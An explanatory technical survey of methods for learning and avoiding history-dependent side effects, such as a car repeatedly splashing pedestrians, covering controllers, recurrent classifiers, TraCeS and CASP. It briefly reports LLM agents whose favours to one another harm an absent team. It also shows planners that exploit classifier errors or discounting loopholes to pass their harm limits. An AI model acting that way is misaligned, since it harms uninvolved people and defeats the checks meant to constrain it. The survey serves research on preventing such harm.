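Harm can also depend on how many agents do something at once, without depending on history. In a warehouse, one robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow corridor causes no problem, but several at once block the way for human workers. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* extends the LMDP method to this case. Each robot first plans its own task. A central monitor then calculates the penalty for their joint behaviour and divides it among them, and the robots replan, still prioritising their tasks over reducing the penalty.

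The monitor divides the penalty among the robots based on how much each could have lowered it. For each robot, it takes the difference between the actual penalty and the lowest penalty possible if only that robot's contribution had changed, for example if it had carried a smaller shelf. It adds the largest possible joint penalty and a tiny constant to this difference, then halves the result to get the robot's score. Each robot receives a share of the actual penalty in proportion to its score.

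The added term keeps the scores positive, but it also assigns blame to robots that did no harm. Suppose two of three robots in a corridor have large shelves and the third has a small, harmless shelf. If the penalty is the natural logarithm of one plus the number of large shelves, the formula assigns about 36 per cent of the blame to each robot with a large shelf and 28 per cent to the third.

In a test with two small wheeled robots, the layout made it impossible to avoid side effects completely. When the robots planned only for their tasks, 40 per cent of the states they encountered were harmful. Blame assignment reduced this to 10 per cent, while two older ways of dividing the penalty gave 39 and 47 per cent. In simulations with 100 robots, the same version of the method took from about six minutes to almost five hours, depending on the task.

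The joint penalty counts robots at one moment, not what one robot has done over time, so the monitor can work from the robots' combined state alone. The method also uses the same formula as before to divide the total slack into an allowance for each state. It may therefore forbid a detour that uses much of the slack at once, even if that detour is a robot's only way to clear the corridor.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents based on large language models that do favours for one another while working on shared software. Some favours harm a team that isn't present. An explicit penalty for such harm reduced its rate from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent among the favours designed as traps. But the penalty worked partly by making the agents less cooperative. The share of favours they granted fell from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, and the success rate of agents that had asked for help also fell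 by seven points.

The same experiments also tried feedback on consequences that appear later. After each round, an automatic check looked for errors. One version of the feedback listed all the files the agents had edited in the last round, and the other identified the exact code that had broken the tests. The results suggest that such feedback can help agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to carry them out. Tracing a failure back to an earlier edit goes further than labelling each action as it happens, but it relies on tests that already recognise the failure, and a car has no such test for when its driving has become intolerable to its passenger.

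## How can a system learn a harmful pattern that nobody specified?

Even if a passenger cannot say whether one fast crossing is acceptable, they can often rate the whole drive. Srivastava and colleagues therefore train their system on complete drives, each labelled "none", "mild" or "severe". Nobody gives the system the 25 per cent rule, so it has to find a pattern that separates the three groups and also works for drives without labels.

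### One label for a whole drive

Even the shortest drive across the driving grid has 28 moves, so assigning a penalty to every action means choosing at least 28 numbers and keeping them consistent. Labelling the whole drive takes one judgement but provides much less information. A label chosen from three categories carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, so 300 labelled drives provide at most about 475 bits.

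The label also doesn't show which moves led to it. Suppose a drive of 28 moves with eight fast crossings gets the label "mild". From this drive alone, the system can't tell whether the cause was all the crossings together, one bad crossing near the end, or something the car did on dry road. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

*Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* points out that blaming every move in the drive equally during training can lead to over-correction, because the system also changes moves that had nothing to do with the harm. Comparing drives gives better evidence. If another drive is identical except that the car slows down at one puddle, and its label is "none", the fast crossings are the likely cause.

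Someone also has to produce the harmful drives. Srivastava and colleagues simulated them with a policy that usually takes the best action for the task and sometimes takes a random one. A car that optimises only the task splashes a pedestrian in every drive on this grid, so the milder examples had to come from the random actions. On a real street, the car would have to soak someone to produce each severe example, unless the company could use recordings from before anyone noticed the problem.

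### How a controller classifies a drive

The classifier is a finite-state controller with a start node, a terminal node and some working nodes in between. It processes a drive one move at a time:

1. The labelling function turns the move into facts. For driving there are four: whether the car is in a puddle with pedestrians nearby, whether it is in a puddle with nobody near, whether its speed is high, and whether it has reached the goal.
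2. The controller moves to another node or stays where it is. The transition probability δ(n | m, σ) is the chance of going from node m to node n when the facts are σ.
3. At the goal, the controller moves to the terminal node and gives a category. The output probability ω(c | m, σ) is the chance of category c if m was the last working node and σ the last set of facts.

The controller outputs only an empty symbol until the car reaches the goal, because the share of fast crossings can still fall below the limit. For a Markovian side effect, the controller could output a category after every move.

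On a route of four moves with two puddles and no pedestrians, one fast puddle crossing is exactly 25 per cent of the route and therefore harmless, while two have a mild side effect. Three working nodes are enough to track this: A for no fast crossings so far, B for one and C for two.

The example uses invented probabilities. The start node counts as zero crossings. A fast crossing raises the count by one with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. No other move changes the count. At the goal, the probability of "mild" is 0 from A, 0.1 from B and 1 from C; otherwise the outcome is "none". The table shows the probability of each node after each move.

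| Move | What the car does | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast through a puddle | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | Empty |
| 2 | Fast on dry road | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | Empty |
| 3 | Fast through a puddle | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.81 | Empty |
| 4 | Fast on dry road to the goal | – | – | – | "Mild" with probability 0.83 |

The last number is 0.18 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.828. If the car crosses the second puddle slowly instead, the probabilities after move 3 are still 0.10 for A and 0.90 for B, but the probability of "mild" is only 0.09. A slow first crossing followed by a fast second one also gives 0.09. The controller's output for a fast second crossing therefore depends on what happened at the first puddle, which no sum of separate penalties can reproduce.

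### Fitting the controller to the labels

The training data contain the facts for each move and the label at the end, but not the controller's nodes. If they included the nodes, counting would be enough to estimate the probabilities. For example, the estimated probability of moving from B to C on a fast crossing would be the share of fast crossings from B that led to C.

*Expectation-maximisation* is a standard method for such missing data. It uses the current probabilities to estimate how likely each node was at each move, then repeats the count using these estimates as fractional counts. Suppose the training data consist of the drive in the table, labelled "mild", and the same drive with a slow second crossing, labelled "none".

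The table shows the result of the *forward pass*, which gives the probability of each node based on the moves so far. The *backward pass* gives the probability that the rest of the drive leads to the correct label. After move 1 of the "mild" drive, that probability is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 from B and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 from A. Multiplying the two passes gives 0.9 × 0.91 = 0.819 for B and 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009 for A. Dividing B's product by the sum of the two gives the estimated probability that the controller was in B, 0.819 / 0.828 = 0.99.

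A label from the end of the drive raises the estimate for the first move from 0.90 to 0.99. In the "none" drive, the same calculation lowers the estimate slightly, to 0.89.

In the *re-estimation* step, the new probability of moving from the start node to B on a fast crossing is 0.94, the average of the two estimates. The "mild" drive ended in B with probability 0.022 and the "none" drive with probability 0.890, so the probability of "mild" from B falls from 0.1 to 0.022 / (0.022 + 0.890) = 0.024. After one round of these updates, the probability of the correct label rises from 0.83 to 0.93 for the "mild" drive and from 0.91 to 0.98 for the "none" drive.

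This example began with nodes that already had a sensible meaning. In real training the probabilities start at random, and a node comes to stand for "one crossing" only through the updates. No round worsens the fit to the labels, but training can still end at a poor solution. Srivastava therefore trained each controller from ten random starts and kept the best result. Each run stopped when a round changed the objective by no more than 0.005.

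The two passes also make the calculation feasible. With five working nodes, a drive of 28 moves has 5²⁷ possible node sequences, or about 7 × 10¹⁸. The computation needed for the passes grows only with the number of drives, their length and the square of the number of nodes. For 300 such drives and a seven-node controller, that is 300 × 28 × 7², or about 412,000 basic steps per round.

### How accurate the learned controllers are

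Srivastava and colleagues trained controllers of different sizes on 300 drives and tested them on 1,155 others. For box-pushing, they used 75 trajectories for training and 305 for testing. They used more examples for driving because its trajectories are longer and its rule is more complex. Node counts include the start and terminal nodes. The F-1 score combines the share of "severe" predictions that are correct with the share of severe drives that the controller identifies, and a perfect score is 1.

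| Nodes | Driving: accuracy | Driving: F-1 score for "severe" | Box-pushing: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.03% | 0.67 | 67.00% |
| 5 | 66.69% | 0.65 | 68.00% |
| 6 | 74.32% | 0.70 | 69.00% |
| 7 | 89.28% | 0.87 | 86.00% |
| 8 | 92.78% | 0.91 | 91.40% |
| 9 | 91.70% | 0.88 | 91.30% |

The controllers have seven nodes for driving and eight for box-pushing, chosen as the smallest sizes with about 90 per cent accuracy and similar scores for all three categories. Larger controllers take longer to train.

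These accuracies may be somewhat optimistic. According to the algorithm in Srivastava's thesis, the best of the ten runs was chosen by its accuracy on the test set, so the same drives were used both to select the controller and to evaluate it. Using a separate set of drives for selection would have avoided this. The percentages are probably averages over several runs, because they don't correspond to whole numbers of test trajectories (92.78 per cent of 1,155 is 1,071.6).

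Some errors are unavoidable, because five working nodes can only approximate the 25 per cent rule. But limited memory doesn't explain the errors on severe drives. The facts about a single move are enough to identify a severe drive, so a controller with one working node to record such a move could recognise every severe drive and raise no false alarms. Even the four-node controller has room for that, yet its F-1 score for "severe" is 0.67, and the seven-node controller's is 0.87. Training must therefore have produced worse solutions than the controllers could represent, perhaps because there were too few examples or because it stopped at a local optimum.

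More nodes don't necessarily help. Srivastava reports that a nine-node driving controller also did worse at avoiding side effects, and attributes this to overfitting, meaning it fitted peculiarities of the training drives. The difference in accuracy between eight and nine nodes is only about 12 drives in 1,155, but overfitting is plausible because a nine-node controller has up to 372 free probabilities, compared with up to 204 for a seven-node controller, and 372 is more than the number of training labels. These counts are based on the 12 possible combinations of the four facts, since a puddle can't both have and lack pedestrians nearby.

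### A recurrent network as the classifier

Low, Kumar and Sanner use a gated recurrent unit, a type of recurrent neural network, instead of a controller. Its memory is a list of numbers that it updates at every step from the current state and action. Gates with values between 0 and 1 set how much of the old list to replace. At the end of the trajectory, the network turns the list into a probability for each category.

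Such a network can count by increasing one of its numbers a little at each harmful step. It can also use a gate to reset the number when the room cools down, as the server-room rule requires. Training adjusts the network's weights to give the correct labels higher probabilities. Nobody has to supply a labelling function, because the network works directly with the state and action.

For the dirty-zone and server-room tasks, the network reached about 99 per cent accuracy with close to 200,000 labelled trajectories, more than 600 times as many as the 300 drives for the controller. The trajectories came from training runs in which the agent optimised only its task. If a person needed 15 minutes to watch and label each trajectory, 300 would take 75 hours and 200,000 would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. A passenger therefore couldn't label that many, though a simulator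 can if the rule is already known.

The accuracies don't show which classifier is better, because the tasks differ. The dirty-zone rule depends on a count with limits of two and four, and a controller with five working nodes could apply it exactly if one of its facts were "in the dirty zone". The 25 per cent rule is harder for a small controller. But the network had to find the zone's boundaries from continuous coordinates, while the controller received "puddle" and "high speed" as ready-made facts. The controller needed less data partly because it was given these facts.

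The amount of data needed also depends on the type of label. For Markovian side effects, Low, Kumar and Sanner trained an ordinary network to classify one state-action pair at a time. It reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy in box-pushing with about 1,700 labelled pairs, and nearly 99 per cent in driving with about 3,500.

A controller is easier to inspect than a recurrent network, whose memory consists of numbers that are usually hard to interpret. An engineer can list the controller's transitions and might find, for example, that one node is reachable only after two fast crossings. They can also construct a drive by hand and follow it from node to node, as in the table above. Srivastava and colleagues give this ease of inspection as a reason to prefer controllers to black-box methods. But a learned controller's nodes have no names, and with seven nodes and up to 204 free probabilities,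 working out what each node represents may still take effort.

The network has an advantage when positions, speeds or temperatures vary continuously, because it can use them directly, while a controller needs a labelling function to turn them into facts first. Toro Icarte and colleagues also learn their reward machines from facts rather than raw observations, and they see this as a strength because the observations can then be continuous or very numerous. In principle, a driving controller could therefore classify drives with continuous speeds if it received "high speed" as a fact. Srivastava and colleagues leave continuous states to future work, since their planner also has to list every state.

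### Who chooses the facts?

Srivastava and colleagues assume that the labelling function comes with the problem. In the driving example, the facts it supplies nearly specify the harm. "Puddle with pedestrians nearby" and "high speed" together describe the severe event exactly. The controller still has to discover that one such move is enough, and that fast crossings with nobody near matter only as a share of the drive. The labelling function directs it to puddles, pedestrians and speed, but nobody gave it the number 25 or told it to consider a share rather than a count.

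This weakens the claim that the method can handle side effects that designers discover only after deployment. Passengers may turn out to dislike hard braking, for example, but none of the four facts records hard braking, and adding nodes won't help.

A partial defence is that a designer could derive the four facts without thinking about splashing, because they come from the goal and from variables already in the navigation model. This works on the driving grid because its state includes puddles and pedestrians. If the designer had left puddles out as irrelevant to navigation, the model would have no variable for them.

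The designer could instead supply many facts as a precaution. Six more yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is raining, whether it is dark and whether the car has just braked hard, would each double the number of combinations, taking it from 12 to 768. In 300 drives of 28 moves, the car makes 8,400 moves, or about 11 per combination on average, and many combinations would never occur. The controller has separate transition probabilities for each combination, so what it learns about a fast crossing on a dry day doesn't carry over to a fast crossing in the rain.

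Toro Icarte and colleagues make the same assumption explicit by calling a machine perfect only with respect to a given labelling function. Their learning method, however, can revise the machine later. It searches for a good machine by changing one transition at a time and testing how well each candidate predicts which facts can occur next. If the agent later meets a combination of facts that the machine had ruled out, the method adds that run to the training data and searches again. The new search can correct a wrong pattern but can't add a fact that the labelling function leaves out.

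The recurrent classifier avoids part of the problem because it can find the relevant features among everything in the state. It still can't use a feature that the state doesn't contain, and having to search the whole state is probably one reason it needs so much data.

### Learning how much each step contributed

*TraCeS*, whose conference version appeared in 2026, needs only accept-or-reject labels. The system is not given the cost of each action or the limit. Such labels can be easier to provide than a written rule. For example, briefly leaving the lane to avoid a pothole may be acceptable at low speed but not on a clear road at high speed, so no fixed limit on time outside the lane fits both cases.

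The method represents the probability that a trajectory has not yet broken the limit as a product, with one factor between 0 and 1 for each step:

P(no violation) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Each factor shows how much that step lowered the probability. Suppose a passenger objects to the third splash, and the predicted probability of no violation is 0.98 after the first, 0.95 after the second and 0.10 after the third. If the dry moves don't change the probability, the factors for the splashes are 0.98, 0.97 and 0.11. Taking the negative logarithm turns them into penalties of 0.02, 0.03 and 2.25 that can be added. The third splash receives almost all of the total penalty, although the action is the same each time.

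This is possible because the cost depends on a memory as well as on the current state and action. The memory is again a gated recurrent unit, with two layers of only four numbers each. The estimator trains on the product, so it needs no labels for individual steps. In the tests, the estimated costs tended to peak near the step where the trajectory crossed the limit, and steps with no true cost received low estimates.

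*TraCeS* also reduces the labelling work by selecting the trajectories whose total cost is most uncertain. It keeps collecting labels as the agent's behaviour changes, because a classifier trained only on early drives may misjudge later ones. In eight of the test tasks, it used about 2,750 to 5,830 labelled trajectories, compared with 6,000 or 12,000 for a simpler method that was also given neither the costs nor the limit.

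The total amount of feedback was larger than these numbers suggest, because they count only the trajectories for retraining the estimator. It had already trained on an existing dataset and reached 89 to 97 per cent accuracy. Each trajectory in these tasks also had a label every 20 steps, so 2,749 trajectories of 1,000 steps for a simulated running robot came with up to 137,450 labels. A person could provide these with less effort by marking only the first checkpoint after the violation, since that determines all later labels.

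In all eight tasks, the learned policies kept the average cost below the hidden limit of 25. In some tasks, they obtained less reward than a standard method that was given the costs and the limit. The running robot's reward, for example, was about 21 per cent lower.

The hidden rule in these tests was always a limit on a total count of harmful steps, so the results give little evidence about rules based on proportions, consecutive runs or the order of events. In a small study, a person labelled trajectories by whether the running robot fell within 150 steps. With 100 labelled trajectories per training run, *TraCeS* avoided falls more often than the two methods it was compared with. But a fall is visible in a single moment, so the study doesn't test whether people can label harm that builds up.

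The method also assumes that later actions can't undo a violation. This holds for a limit of three splashes but not for the 25 per cent rule. If labels are given at checkpoints, a drive that exceeds 25 per cent only at first would change from rejected to accepted. The product can't represent that change because it never rises. If the only label comes at the end, the estimator could keep the probability high and lower it at the last move, but it would then attribute the violation to the arrival instead of the puddles. *TraCeS* doesn't distinguish mild from severe harm, and leaves graded labels to future work.

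*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) describes another approach, in which a system learns from trajectories where an expert completes the task safely, without examples of harm. The system can observe the task rewards but not the constraints or their costs. It scores each state-action pair by combining expected reward with an estimate of how safe the states are, and aims to make the demonstrated behaviour likely without becoming too cautious.

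Learning from safe demonstrations would avoid the need to splash pedestrians to collect labelled examples of severe drives. However, scores for state-action pairs can't express a limit on repeated puddle crossings unless the state includes a count of earlier ones. Safe demonstrations also show only what is acceptable. If an expert drives fast through one puddle in each demonstration, the system can infer that one crossing is fine, but it can't tell whether the expert stopped at one because a second would have been harmful or because the route had only one puddle.

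## How can a system plan around a pattern it has learned?

Recognising a harmful drive helps only if the car can change how it drives before the drive ends. How well it can do this depends on what it remembers, as a small example shows.

A car passes through three blocks. Each block has a puddle with probability 0.5, which the car can detect only when it reaches the block. Crossing a puddle fast instead of slowly saves 1 unit. The passenger forbids more than one fast crossing per drive.

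A car that remembers its earlier crossings can take the first puddle fast and any later ones slowly. It saves 1 unless all three blocks are dry, so on average it saves 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. A car without memory can base its speed only on the block it is in and whether that block has a puddle. If it sometimes takes puddles fast on two different blocks, it may take two fast on the same drive. It therefore has to pick one block in advance, and saves at most 0.5 on average.

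Suppose the planner replaces the passenger's rule with a limit of one fast crossing per drive *on average*. The car without memory can now drive fast at the first two blocks, which saves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. But both blocks have puddles in a quarter of drives, and the car then breaks the original rule.

The passenger might instead tolerate a broken rule in 10 per cent of drives. A car with memory should then break the rule at block 2 rather than block 3, because once a drive has two fast crossings, a third adds no further harm. Breaking the rule at block 2 gains 1 plus an expected 0.5 at block 3. The first two blocks both have puddles in 25 per cent of drives, so the car can take the second puddle fast in 40 per cent of those drives. Its expected saving is 0.875 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.025.

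| Rule | Memory | Average saving | Drives with two or more fast crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never two fast crossings | Yes | 0.875 | 0% |
| Never two fast crossings | No | 0.5 | 0% |
| One fast crossing on average | No | 1.0 | 25% |
| Two or more in at most 10% of drives | Yes | 1.025 | 10% |
| Two or more in at most 10% of drives | No | 0.7 | 10% |
| No rule | Either | 1.5 | 50% |

### CASP's linear program

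Srivastava and colleagues call their method controller-assisted safe planning (CASP). CASP searches for the best policy in the product MDP, which pairs each state s with a node u of the learned controller.

Searching over policies directly is hard because the limits on harm are not linear in the policy's probabilities. In the three-block example, the chance of driving fast through puddles at both of the first two blocks is 0.25 × p₁ × p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of driving fast at each puddle. CASP avoids such products by solving for occupancy measures instead. The occupancy measure y(u, s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the car takes action a in state s while the controller is in node u.

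The objective and all the constraints are weighted sums of the y values, so the problem is a linear program, which standard software can solve. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits this reformulation of constrained MDPs to Altman (1999). The objective is the expected task reward:

maximise Σ r(s, a) y(u, s, a)

The *flow constraints* make sure that some policy can actually produce the y values. For every pair (u′, s′):

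Σₐ y(u′, s′, a) = b₀(u′, s′) + γ Σ P(u′, s′ | u, s, a) y(u, s, a)

The left-hand side is the expected number of times the car acts in this pair. The right-hand side adds the probability b₀ of starting there to the expected number of arrivals from other pairs, discounted by one step. No y value may be negative.

Without the discount, the inflow to the pair "one fast crossing so far" and "block 2 with a puddle" is 0.25, because the car drives fast through a puddle at block 1 in half of all drives, and half of those drives reach another puddle at block 2. In the plan with the 10 per cent tolerance, y is 0.10 for driving fast in this pair and 0.15 for driving slowly, which also adds up to 0.25.

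The next equation calculates the expected frequency of each category c of side effect:

y(c) = Σ y(u, s, a) Σ P(u⊥, s′ | u, s, a) ω(c | u, σ)

Here u⊥ is the terminal node, σ stands for the facts about the move, and the inner sum is over the next states s′. For each move, the equation multiplies the chance that the move ends the drive by the chance ω that the controller then outputs category c. After that, the controller stays in the terminal node and outputs only an empty symbol, so each drive counts once. In the example, the frequency of "two or more fast crossings" is 0.10.

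The user sets a limit α for each category, and the program requires y(c) ≤ α. The last constraint applies the slack ζ to the task as a whole:

V\* − Σ r(s, a) y(u, s, a) ≤ ζ

In the example, the best plan without any rule saves 1.5. A plan that never breaks the passenger's rule saves 0.875, which is 0.625 less. If the slack is 0.5 and the limit on harm is zero, no plan meets both constraints. The user then has to either grant more slack or accept harm in at least one drive in twelve, which raises the saving to the required 1.0.

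The solution also gives a multiplier for each limit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that this multiplier is the constraint's shadow price, the rate at which the objective would improve as the limit is loosened. In the example, the shadow price is 1.5 near a limit of 10 per cent, so tolerating one more harmful drive in a hundred improves the objective by 0.015 per drive. A passenger who finds it hard to choose a limit may find that figure easier to judge.

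On the driving grid, with 450 location-speed states, eight actions and a seven-node controller, the program has up to 25,200 unknowns and 3,150 flow constraints. An exact memory for the 25 per cent rule would have 92 values for drives of up to 60 steps, which would raise the number of unknowns to 331,200.

### From the solution to a moving car

The policy follows from the solution by division:

π(a | u, s) = y(u, s, a) / Σ y(u, s, a′)

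The sum is over all actions a′. At the second puddle in the example, the probability of driving fast is 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4. The plan is random here because driving fast every time would exceed the limit, and never driving fast would leave some of the tolerance unused.

Under the same plan, the car drives fast at a puddle in block 3 after no fast crossings, slowly after one, and fast again after two. Location and speed are the same in all three cases, so the car has to track its memory node while driving. If the software restarts halfway and resets the node, the plan allows the car one more fast crossing.

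The instruction to drive fast after two fast crossings results from using categories. The drive already counts as harmful, so slowing down for the next pedestrian would not change its category. A designer can add a more serious category for three fast crossings, but the same problem then occurs at the fourth.

For some pairs, all the y values are zero, so the division is undefined. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the policy can be arbitrary in such states because they are unreachable, but they are unreachable only according to the model. With a limit of zero, the example's plan never reaches the node for two fast crossings, but a real car might reach it if it detects a puddle too late to slow down. The designer should therefore choose a cautious action for these pairs, such as driving slowly through every puddle.

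### What the guarantee covers

CASP gives two guarantees that rest on different assumptions. The bound on task loss depends only on the navigation model's transition probabilities and rewards, so it holds even if the controller has learned the wrong pattern. The bound on harm holds for the learned controller, and Srivastava and colleagues say the program solves the original problem only up to the controller's accuracy.

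Classification errors therefore carry over into the plan. Suppose the controller in the three-block example fails to register a fast crossing with probability 0.1, and the limit on harm is zero. The program finds a plan in which the car drives fast whenever the node shows no earlier fast crossing, and predicts no harm. But in 10 per cent of drives with a puddle, the node still shows zero after the first fast crossing, so the car takes the next puddle fast too. Half of all drives have at least two puddles, so the car breaks the rule in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 per cent of drives.

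The planner can exploit the error because Srivastava and colleagues assume that the car observes the node. Since the learned transitions are random, the software must draw each new node at random to match the plan. Always choosing the most likely node would fix this example, but the car would no longer follow the process for which the program calculated its limits.

Accuracy on old drives is also a poor guide to how much harm remains. The test drives came from a policy that mostly optimised the task, whereas the new plan favours drives the controller classifies as harmless, including harmful ones it misclassifies. Checking the new behaviour directly is more reliable. If a passenger labels 59 new drives and finds none harmful, the true rate of harmful drives is below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

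The program also takes the transition probabilities as known. If wet roads make the car slide more often than the model predicts, neither bound is guaranteed to hold. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) uses robust optimisation to plan when these probabilities are uncertain.

The limit applies to the average over all drives, so the plan can concentrate the harm in a few situations. In the example, the car breaks the rule in 10 per cent of all drives but in 40 per cent of those with puddles at both of the first two blocks. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead limits the expected future cost after every possible history. If the second fast crossing costs 1 and the limit is 0.1 everywhere, the car may make that crossing with a probability of at most 0.1, even in rare situations.

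### How discounting loosens the limit

CASP discounts harm in the same way as travel costs. Srivastava proves that the program's y(c) equals the probability of category c at each step, multiplied by that step's discount factor and summed over all steps. A history-dependent side effect gets its category only at the end of the drive, when the discount factor is smallest.

With γ = 0.99, harm recorded after 60 steps has a weight of 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55, so a limit of 0.1 permits a harm probability of about 0.1 / 0.55 ≈ 0.18. After 28 steps, the weight is 0.75 and the permitted probability is 0.13. With the discount factor of 0.95 from the 2022 experiments, harm after 60 steps would have a weight below 0.05, so a limit of 0.1 would permit it in every drive.

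A limit of zero avoids this problem, because a discounted probability is zero only if the probability itself is zero. With a limit above zero, the car benefits from arriving late, but the slack keeps this effect small. If every move succeeds, a slack of 25 per cent allows about eight extra moves on a drive of 28, which raises the permitted probability only from 0.13 to 0.14.

Another loophole is that a car doesn't get a category if it never arrives. With γ = 0.99, driving fast for ever has a discounted cost of 100, compared with 24.5 for a drive of 28 moves. A slack of 25 per cent would allow this in about 8 per cent of drives, even with a limit of zero. On the driving grid the planner has no reason to do this, since slowing down at a puddle adds far less cost. It might drive for ever in a task where avoiding harm has a high cost.

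If all drives have about the same length, the designer can correct the limit by hand. For 60 steps, entering 0.055 instead of 0.1 gives the intended probability. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives costs their own discount factor, separate from the one for rewards. This is harder to do in CASP's program because it would need a second set of y values, and requiring both sets to produce the same policy would make the problem non-linear again.

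Not discounting at all is simpler. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) uses the fact that expected visit counts stay finite without discounting if every policy eventually ends the process. A car could still circle forever, but its undiscounted cost would then be infinite, which no finite slack allows. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) solves a related problem, reaching a goal while avoiding bad states, as a constrained MDP with long-run average rewards instead of discounted ones.

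### The Lagrangian method

In *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, Low, Kumar and Sanner plan with their recurrent classifier instead of a controller. The classifier has no list of nodes to combine with the states, so they train a neural network as the policy, adjusting its parameters θ gradually.

The constraint on the share of harmful drives becomes E[Ĉᵢ(τ)] ≤ dᵢ, where Ĉᵢ(τ) is the classifier's probability that the drive τ belongs to category i, and dᵢ is the limit for that category. The harm is not discounted, so a limit of 0.1 allows at most one drive in ten to fall in that category, regardless of how long the drives are.

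The method moves the constraint into the objective. With J for the expected task reward, it works with

L(λ, θ) = J(θ) − Σ λᵢ (E[Ĉᵢ(τ)] − dᵢ)

λᵢ is the *Lagrange multiplier*, which acts as a penalty for exceeding the limit. Training changes θ to increase L and λ to decrease it. If too many drives are harmful, λ rises, and the next policy updates put more weight on avoiding harm. If the share of harmful drives is below the limit, λ falls, but never below zero.

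In one navigation task, λ started at 1 and had a learning rate of 0.003. If the limit were 5 per cent and 45 per cent of drives were harmful, each update would add 0.003 × (0.45 − 0.05) = 0.0012 to λ. After 1,000 such updates, λ would be 2.2.

In the three-block example, λ should settle at 1.5 for a car with memory and a limit of 10 per cent. A penalty between 1 and 1.5 per harmful drive leads to harm in 25 per cent of drives, and a penalty above 1.5 leads to none. At exactly 1.5 the two plans are equally good, and the car meets the limit exactly by using the more harmful plan in 40 per cent of drives. Because the harm rate changes so abruptly at 1.5, training can swing back and forth around the limit, a tendency that *TraCeS* describes as well known for Lagrangian methods.

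A more basic limitation of Low, Kumar and Sanner's policy is that it chooses each action from the current state alone, even though their classifier keeps a memory of the whole drive. In the three-block example with a limit of 10 per cent, such a policy saves at most 0.7, while a policy like CASP's saves 1.025. In principle, a designer could give the policy the classifier's memory as an additional input. Without it, the car can learn which puddles to avoid, but it can't drive differently once it has used up its allowance.

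### Two ways to estimate the gradient

To change the policy, the method needs the gradient of E[Ĉᵢ(τ)], which gives the direction in which each parameter changes the predicted harm. Low, Kumar and Sanner compare two estimates. The *model-free* one averages this expression over simulated drives:

(Ĉᵢ(τ) − dᵢ) Σₜ ∇ log π(sₜ, aₜ)

The sum covers every action in the drive and multiplies each action's term by the same factor. Suppose the classifier gives a drive of 28 actions a 0.9 probability of harm, and the limit is 0.05. The factor is 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, so the update lowers the probability of all 28 actions, even a slow crossing earlier in the drive, although only two fast crossings caused the harm.

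Over enough drives, the blame for irrelevant actions cancels out. A left turn on dry road and a right turn on dry road both lose probability in harmful drives, and neither gains an advantage over the other. But with a limited number of drives, 26 of the 28 terms add only noise to the estimate, and classification errors add more.

The *model-based* estimate uses how the classifier works, not just its output. It writes each next state as a fixed function of the previous state, the action and a random number drawn in advance, for example

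sₜ₊₁ = μ(sₜ, aₜ) + σ(sₜ, aₜ) · ξₜ₊₁

where μ is the average next state, σ is its spread and ξ is the random number. The actions get the same treatment, with a smooth approximation for discrete choices. Once the random numbers are fixed, the whole drive and its predicted harm are a function of θ. The method can then calculate how a small change in any one action would change the prediction, including its effect on later states.

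Suppose the classifier depends only on the number n of fast crossings, with Ĉ = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(n − 1.5))), and treats speed as continuous. With two fast crossings, Ĉ is 0.88 and its derivative with respect to n is 0.42. Each crossing gets this derivative and moves on dry road get zero, so the update changes the car's speed only at the puddles.

This precision disappears far from the threshold. With three fast crossings, Ĉ is 0.998 and the derivative is only about 0.01. Slowing down at one puddle would still leave two fast crossings, so the classifier provides almost no guidance, even though slowing down at two would solve the problem. A policy that has so far optimised only the task may well start with three fast crossings. Low, Kumar and Sanner recommend starting with a multiplier above zero, so that the policy doesn't settle in this region early on, and regularising the classifier to keep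 its output away from 0 and 1.

### What each method needs

| | CASP | Model-based gradient | Model-free gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions | Known probabilities | Known, in a form with derivatives | Simulated or recorded drives from the current policy |
| States | A finite list | Discrete or continuous | Discrete or continuous |
| Policy depends on | State and memory node | State | State |
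| Computation | One linear program | Many rounds of simulated drives | Many rounds of simulated drives |
| Solution | Best plan for the learned controller | Local optimum | Local optimum |

The 2023 experiments used 1,000 training rounds for the grid tasks and 5,000 for tasks with continuous states. CASP requires no training rounds, but its program grows with the number of states multiplied by the number of nodes, so each additional state variable can make the program much larger.

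A car that has to learn the transition probabilities could also learn in the product MDP. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) points out that ordinary learning algorithms do badly there because the product usually has a large state space. The chance of sliding on a given cell doesn't depend on how many people the car has splashed, but an algorithm that treats every pair as a separate state has to relearn it for each of the seven nodes.

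### Turning whole-drive labels into step costs

Several newer methods convert judgements of whole drives into costs for single steps, so that standard constrained planners can use them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) trains a safety model to estimate how much each part of a trajectory contributes to the trajectory's safety label, and adapts the trade-off between reward and safety during training. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) starts from recordings that show only whether a safety monitor stopped the run. This method could suit test cars whose human drivers take over when something goes wrong.

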